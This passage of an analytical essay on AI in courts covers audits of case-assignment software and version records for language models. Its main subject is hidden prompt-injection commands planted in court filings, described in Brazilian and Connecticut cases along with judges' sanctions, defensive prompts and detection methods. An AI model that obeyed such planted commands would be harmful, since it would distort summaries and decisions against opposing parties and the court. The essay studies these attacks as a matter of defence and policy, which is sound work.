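However, Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing a program's code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that a process is fair. People do not need the code when they can check the result directly, as in the draw described above, and the published program may not be the one that ran. Some American polling places, for example, used updated voting software instead of the version officials had certified. Reading the official code would not have exposed an employee of an American lottery association who was convicted after he installed software on the computer that drew the winning numbers and used it to buy winning tickets.

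IRIS-BH's *Process distribution algorithms between opacity and the demand for transparency* asks who has access to the code used in Brazil's courts and who runs it.

An independent audit is the middle option. The auditors read the code in confidence, test it, and publish their findings with the hash of the version they examined. They can later visit unannounced, copy the program from the court's server and compare its hash with the published one. They need the code because, according to Kroll and colleagues, the weakest way to examine a program is to feed it inputs and watch the outputs. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Judiciary*, Ashwathappa, Verghese and colleagues propose a regulatory body within India's judiciary whose work would include certifying and auditing algorithms. That would keep the government away from the courts' software, but judges would be supervising their own institution.

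An audit can also be inconclusive. The University of Brasília examined the Supreme Federal Court's system in 2018. *Sistema de sorteio justo, rastreável e auditável para aplicações legais* (Abeni and Lins, 2020) reports that the university had no objection to releasing the code but could not carry the audit far enough to confirm that the system was reliable.

Courts could make the auditors' job much easier by separating the draw from the rest of the case management software. The five steps above need only a short program, which a court could publish in full and outsiders could check in a day. The much larger remaining system, which holds personal data and connects to other agencies, could stay confidential and undergo regular audits.

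### Version records for language models

None of these measures applies fully to a language model. Publishing the code would reveal little, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. The same product can also behave differently from one day to the next for several reasons, and a court can identify which one is responsible only if it kept a record of each at the time.

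| What to record | In practice | What it can answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's exact version label, or the hash of the model file | Had the model changed since the court tested it? |
| Instructions | The full text of the standing instructions and the user's request | Did someone tell the model to leave material out? |
| Retrieved documents | A list of the passages the model received, with their hashes | Did the model receive the relevant document? |
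| Settings | The level of randomness, the maximum length and similar choices | Could the settings have cut the answer short? |
| Output | The complete text as the user first saw it | Did the error come from the model or from later editing? |

In the tile case, these records would show why the summary left out the builder's letter, and therefore what needs to be fixed. If the letter isn't among the retrieved documents, the search step failed, perhaps because the scan was unreadable. If the standing instructions limit the summary to the first twenty pages, the court can look up who wrote and approved that limit. If the letter was retrieved and the instructions were sound, either the model made a mistake or something in the supplier's filing caused the error.

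The court can easily verify the version of a model that runs on its own server by hashing the file. When the model runs on the supplier's computers, the court has only the supplier's version label. It can send the same twenty test questions every morning and look for a sudden change in the answers, but small differences don't prove that the model has changed, because a commercial model may word the same answer differently on two occasions even at the lowest level of randomness. This variation also means that the court must store the output itself, since an auditor who can repeat the random draw of a judge years later may still never be able to reproduce a summary.

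Such records contain confidential evidence and reveal some of the judge's thinking. The court can keep the text under its own control and send only hashes outside. A short entry such as "granted" needs a long random value added before hashing, as the parties' numbers did, or anyone could guess the entry from its hash. Auditors rarely need to know which judge wrote a request, so the court can replace names with codes and restrict who may reverse them.

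Few institutions seem to do this yet. Williams cites work by software practitioners and state governments that found little infrastructure for auditing AI or recording AI incidents.

Even a perfect record does not show whether the output was right. Williams cites research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Newer products may do better, but those errors did not require tampering. An unchanged model can also become less accurate when the law changes. Suppose that in March parliament extends the time for appeal from 14 to 30 days, but the court still uses the version of the model it approved in January. The model could then draft an order that wrongly rejects an appeal filed on day 20, even though the hash matches and two people signed every setting.

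## Hidden instructions in case filings

A litigant can distort what a language model writes without changing its version, settings or instructions, because the court gives the model the litigant's documents. Brazilian courts began fining lawyers for this in May 2026, and a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant for it a few months later.

### Why a model can take evidence for a command

A language model receives the court's standing instructions, the judge's request and the filings as one stream of text. Developers train models to give the court's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency, and no code enforces it. *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), technical note 19/2026 of the Minas Gerais courts' intelligence centre (CIJMG), describes the problem as an inability to tell instructions from data.

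Legal documents make the problem worse because they are full of requests. In a normal appeal, the appellant asks the court to overturn a judgment, and the model has to report that request without acting on it. To do this, it must infer from context who is addressing whom.

The judge and the model may also receive different text from the same filing. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the Mato Grosso bar, explains that most AI systems extract the characters stored in a file and do not look at the page as a person would. Sagin adds that newer models are better at resisting simple attempts to manipulate them, but that none is immune.

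CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) lists the possible effects of hidden instructions, including a distorted summary, a missing argument and a change in a case's priority.

### The Parauapebas ruling

The first known sanction for hiding instructions in a case filing came in a labour dispute. Elisandro Martins de Barros sued Renato Ribeiro de Lima in Parauapebas, in the Brazilian state of Pará, over three years of unregistered work. His petition contained a hidden command for any AI to answer the claim weakly. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, the defendant never filed a response or came to the hearing. The court used Galileu, a generative AI tool that a regional labour court developed and the labour courts' national council then spread to other courts.

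On 12 May 2026 Judge Luiz Carlos de Araujo Santos Junior upheld part of the claim and fined the worker's two lawyers about R$84,250, which is 10% of the claim's value of R$842,500.87. He made them jointly liable for the fine and reported them to the state bar and the regional court's inspectorate.

Accounts differ on who noticed the text. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* credits the court's AI. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, cites a report by the news outlet G1 that Galileu raised an alert and blocked the content. Sagin writes that the court discovered the text while analysing the file, and Lerer writes that a clerk made it visible. The passages they quote from the ruling don't settle this. The accounts are compatible if Galileu raised the alert and a clerk then uncovered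 the words, as later happened in Bahia.

In the passage of the ruling that Zeller translates, the judge found that the lawyers wanted to influence "any AI system used by the opposing party or by the court itself". The command was better suited to the opponent's AI, since contesting a claim is the defendant's job. But it would have reached any model that read the petition, so it was reasonable to count the court as a target too.

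The judge relied on the duty of good faith in Article 5 of the Code of Civil Procedure and on Article 77, which allows fines of up to 20% of the claim's value for acts against the dignity of justice. Article 77 generally exempts lawyers from these fines and leaves their discipline to the bar, but he held that the exemption protects lawyers' independence in representing clients and does not cover a lawyer who acts as an "agent of sabotage". He did not fine the worker, who had no part in drafting the petition.

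Sagin considers this reasoning solid. But it relies on an exception that the exemption does not state, and a higher court could decide that only the bar may punish the lawyers. No appeal ruling in the case has been reported.

### Bahia, Minas Gerais and Paraíba

The Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, in Bahia, found a hidden command in a motorcycle courier's appeal over unpaid overtime. Galileu flagged "anomalous imperative behaviour" but highlighted only the last two words of the command. Staff found the rest by copying the text into a word processor, and the court's IT department confirmed the finding.

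Léa Nunes, the judge who led the case, wanted to fine the courier as well as his lawyer, but her two colleagues held that the courier had taken no part and should not be punished. The court fined only the lawyer, charging him 10% of the claim's value for bad-faith litigation plus R$30,000 for an act against the dignity of justice. It also reported him to the bar, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The judges then ignored the hidden command and decided the appeal on the evidence, awarding the courier overtime that the first court had refused.

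The Minas Gerais case reached Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, which had not detected such an attempt before. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reports that the case began with a dispute over a post in the state prosecution service. The hidden passage was more than 400 words long, appeared twice, and gave arguments for the appeal and the desired result. The lawyer admitted writing it but said his client had not known about it. He said he had acted in distress because the lower courts had not considered his argument.

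The court's technology department alerted Justice Cristiano Zanin, who said he does not use AI to prepare his votes. When voting opened on 25 September, he and Justice Alexandre de Moraes voted for a fine of two minimum wages, or R$3,242. Maia (2026) reports in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* that Moraes fined another lawyer R$5,000 days later. That lawyer's client was accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings.

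The Parauapebas fine was 26 times the one Zanin proposed, partly because some judges calculate the fine from the value of the claim. That value is a poor indicator of how much harm the command could do.

One lawyer in the state of Paraíba has challenged such fines. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that a judge in the town of Sousa imposed fines totalling R$32,800, and that in June the appeal judge Onaldo Queiroga refused an urgent request to suspend them. The refusal keeps the fines in force for now but does not decide whether they were lawful.

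### The Connecticut case

Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group for privacy violations and discrimination, among other claims. In late July 2026 he filed documents containing hidden instructions for any AI system to side with him. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone at the court noticed odd gaps in the layout and looked more closely. Connecticut's courts do not use AI to review filings, so the instructions could not have affected the court.

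Judge Walter Spader Jr. still sanctioned Elliott, who may continue his case but has to file everything on paper. Elliott had hidden jokes and a link to a cartoon clip in later filings, and Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* notes that the court had explicitly warned him. Spader wrote that courts read the filings of people without lawyers generously, within limits. He also welcomed the honest use of AI by people who cannot afford a lawyer.

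Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one side contacts the judge without the other side's knowledge. Parties may try to influence a decision only where their opponent can hear and answer them. He asked readers to imagine a litigant sending an automated agent to speak secretly to a juror during a trial.

The comparison to a secret letter to a judge explains why the attempt was wrong even though it failed, since such a letter is improper even if the judge never opens it. It also treats the opponent as a victim, whereas a computer-crime charge would focus on the court's system. But the comparison covers only secret messages. If a party printed the same command openly on page 80 of an annex, the opponent could read it and object, but a model might still follow it.

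Elliott told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" that could only have revealed whether the court used AI. This is unconvincing, because a harmless marker would have done the same without asking for a favourable result. His objection to the sanction is more convincing, because courts scan paper filings and hidden text could still reach a computer.

Spader mentioned a recent Brazilian case in his decision. DOL's *Decisão judicial do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026) reports that a ruling from Pará became a reference in a US case, probably the one Spader decided.

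### Technical note 19/2026 and the call for new rules

The Minas Gerais courts' intelligence centre issued its note on 5 May 2026, a week before the Parauapebas ruling. The note distinguishes lawyers who carelessly cite cases invented by AI from those who deliberately plant commands. For the second group, it recommends fines for bad-faith litigation and for acts against the dignity of justice, as well as reports to the bar and prosecutors. It says that before fining a party for an act against the dignity of justice, the judge should ask whether the filing contains a hidden command and warn the party of the consequences. CIJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026) records that the courts of Acre adopted the note in July.

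The note also includes a defensive prompt that judges can add to their own requests. It tells the AI to ignore commands in the file and to report who inserted them, where, and what it did in response. Those instructions are useful, but the prompt then tells the AI to draft a section that condemns the party, sets the fine at the legal maximum and orders reports to the bar and prosecutors.

The draft sanction conflicts with the rest of the note, which tells judges to ask the party first and never to let AI weigh facts or evidence. A judge who uses the prompt would see a complete condemnation before hearing any explanation. The prompt also names the party as the one to condemn, although the courts in Parauapebas and Bahia found that the clients had done nothing wrong. Courts could keep the report and delete the draft sanction.

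In Europe, CEPEJ has called for procedural and criminal rules against this kind of manipulation. Brazil's cases suggest that a general duty of good faith can be enough to justify a fine. It is less clear whether criminal law applies. Article 347 of Brazil's Criminal Code punishes people who artificially change the state of a place, thing or person to mislead a judge or expert. The note argues that planting a command in a document qualifies, while Sagin calls the point controversial. Lerer says that Argentina's procedural rules do not mention hidden instructions. Brazilian judges have had to improvise on what intent must be proved and whether the lawyer or the client pays the fine. A specific rule could settle both questions.

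### What each defence misses

| Defence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the visible page with the extracted text | Words in the file that a reader cannot see | Commands printed in plain view |
| Mark filings as data and tell the model not to obey them | Many simple commands | Commands that the model follows anyway |
| Filter the output | Confidential data, or a "summary" that grants a request | A slanted summary in neutral language |
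| Require a source for every statement | Claims with no support in the file | Facts that the summary leaves out |
| Have a second model check the first | Some distorted outputs | Commands that mislead both models |
| Have a person read the original | Distorted or missing facts | The hidden text itself |

The second defence makes the model less likely to obey a hidden command but can't rule it out, because the warning reaches the model as text in the same input as the command. 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against him. When asked about hidden commands, it replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This is encouraging, but it was one test of one crude command, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. A court would also want to be told about the text without having to ask.

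The CNJ's note of 9 June 2026 recommends combining several defences, starting before the text reaches the model. Separate software should extract the text, send the visible part to the model and keep anything suspicious apart, with a record of where it came from and why it was removed. The Minas Gerais note suggests filters that delete hidden text, which would protect the model but could destroy the evidence. The CNJ also wants courts to record each detection in the case file. This addresses Spader's concern about secrecy, because the opponent then learns of the attempt and can respond.

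Sagin found no public evidence that Brazilian court systems generally filter documents in this way, and wrote that they rely mainly on human review, logs and training. *Prompt injection em petições e o paradoxo da integridade processual* shifts some of the responsibility to courts by treating their failure to detect hidden commands as a breach of Resolution 615.

The two Brazilian notes differ on whether human review is enough. According to the Minas Gerais note, critical reading by the judge's staff neutralises commands that get past the filters. The CNJ considers review necessary but insufficient, and warns that it can become a formality in busy courts unless staff can see the sources, logs and suspicious passages. Reviewers find it hard to spot omissions, which fits the CNJ's view better.

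### Punishing an attempt that could not have worked

Under both the Parauapebas ruling and Spader's decision, an attempt is improper even if it fails. The Brazilian judge held that the wrong is complete once the lawyer files the document, whatever happens next. Spader wrote, "that the attempt failed to strike a target does not excuse its impropriety".

There are good practical reasons to punish hidden commands without requiring proof that they worked. Litigants rarely know whether a court uses AI, so whether a command can work depends on luck. To prove an effect, courts would have to show that a summary would have been different without the command, and they may be unable to reproduce the summary. If such proof were required, a litigant could try repeatedly and risk punishment only in the rare cases where someone could prove that a command had worked.

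The argument against penalties is that the hidden text harmed nobody. In Connecticut it did not reach a court AI, and in Parauapebas there was no defence lawyer to mislead. Brazil's Criminal Code does not punish attempts that could not have succeeded, which might prevent a conviction where the court used no AI. But that rule applies to crimes, not to procedural fines, which also serve to keep the case fair.

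Judges can consider the lack of harm when they set a sanction. According to Sagin, this was one reason the Parauapebas judge imposed only half the maximum. Spader's sanction cost Elliott no money and restricted only the means he had misused.

### The risk to innocent filers

Hidden text is often harmless. Scanned documents commonly contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and some files include picture descriptions for blind readers. A lawyer may also reuse an old template without noticing a colleague's leftover comment.

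Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms if few filings contain hidden commands. Suppose a court receives 100,000 filings a year and 20 contain a hidden command. A detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise 19 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct, so an alert should prompt a person to check the filing and should never trigger a sanction by itself.

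The wording of hidden text is usually better evidence of its purpose than the formatting. A search layer contains the same words as the visible page, whereas a command is written to get a particular result from a machine. Spader made a similar distinction when he accepted that Elliott's later jokes were not attempts to influence a decision, though he still thought they did not belong in a court filing.

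A court that finds a real command still does not know who wrote it. The Parauapebas judge held the lawyers responsible because they had signed the petition, which makes sense for a document that lawyers draft themselves. Holding them responsible would be unfair if the command was in an annex from the client or a template from another firm. The court should therefore preserve the original file, show both sides the passage and ask the lawyer to explain it before deciding on a fine. If the lawyer did not know about the text, the court can order a clean copy instead of imposing a fine.
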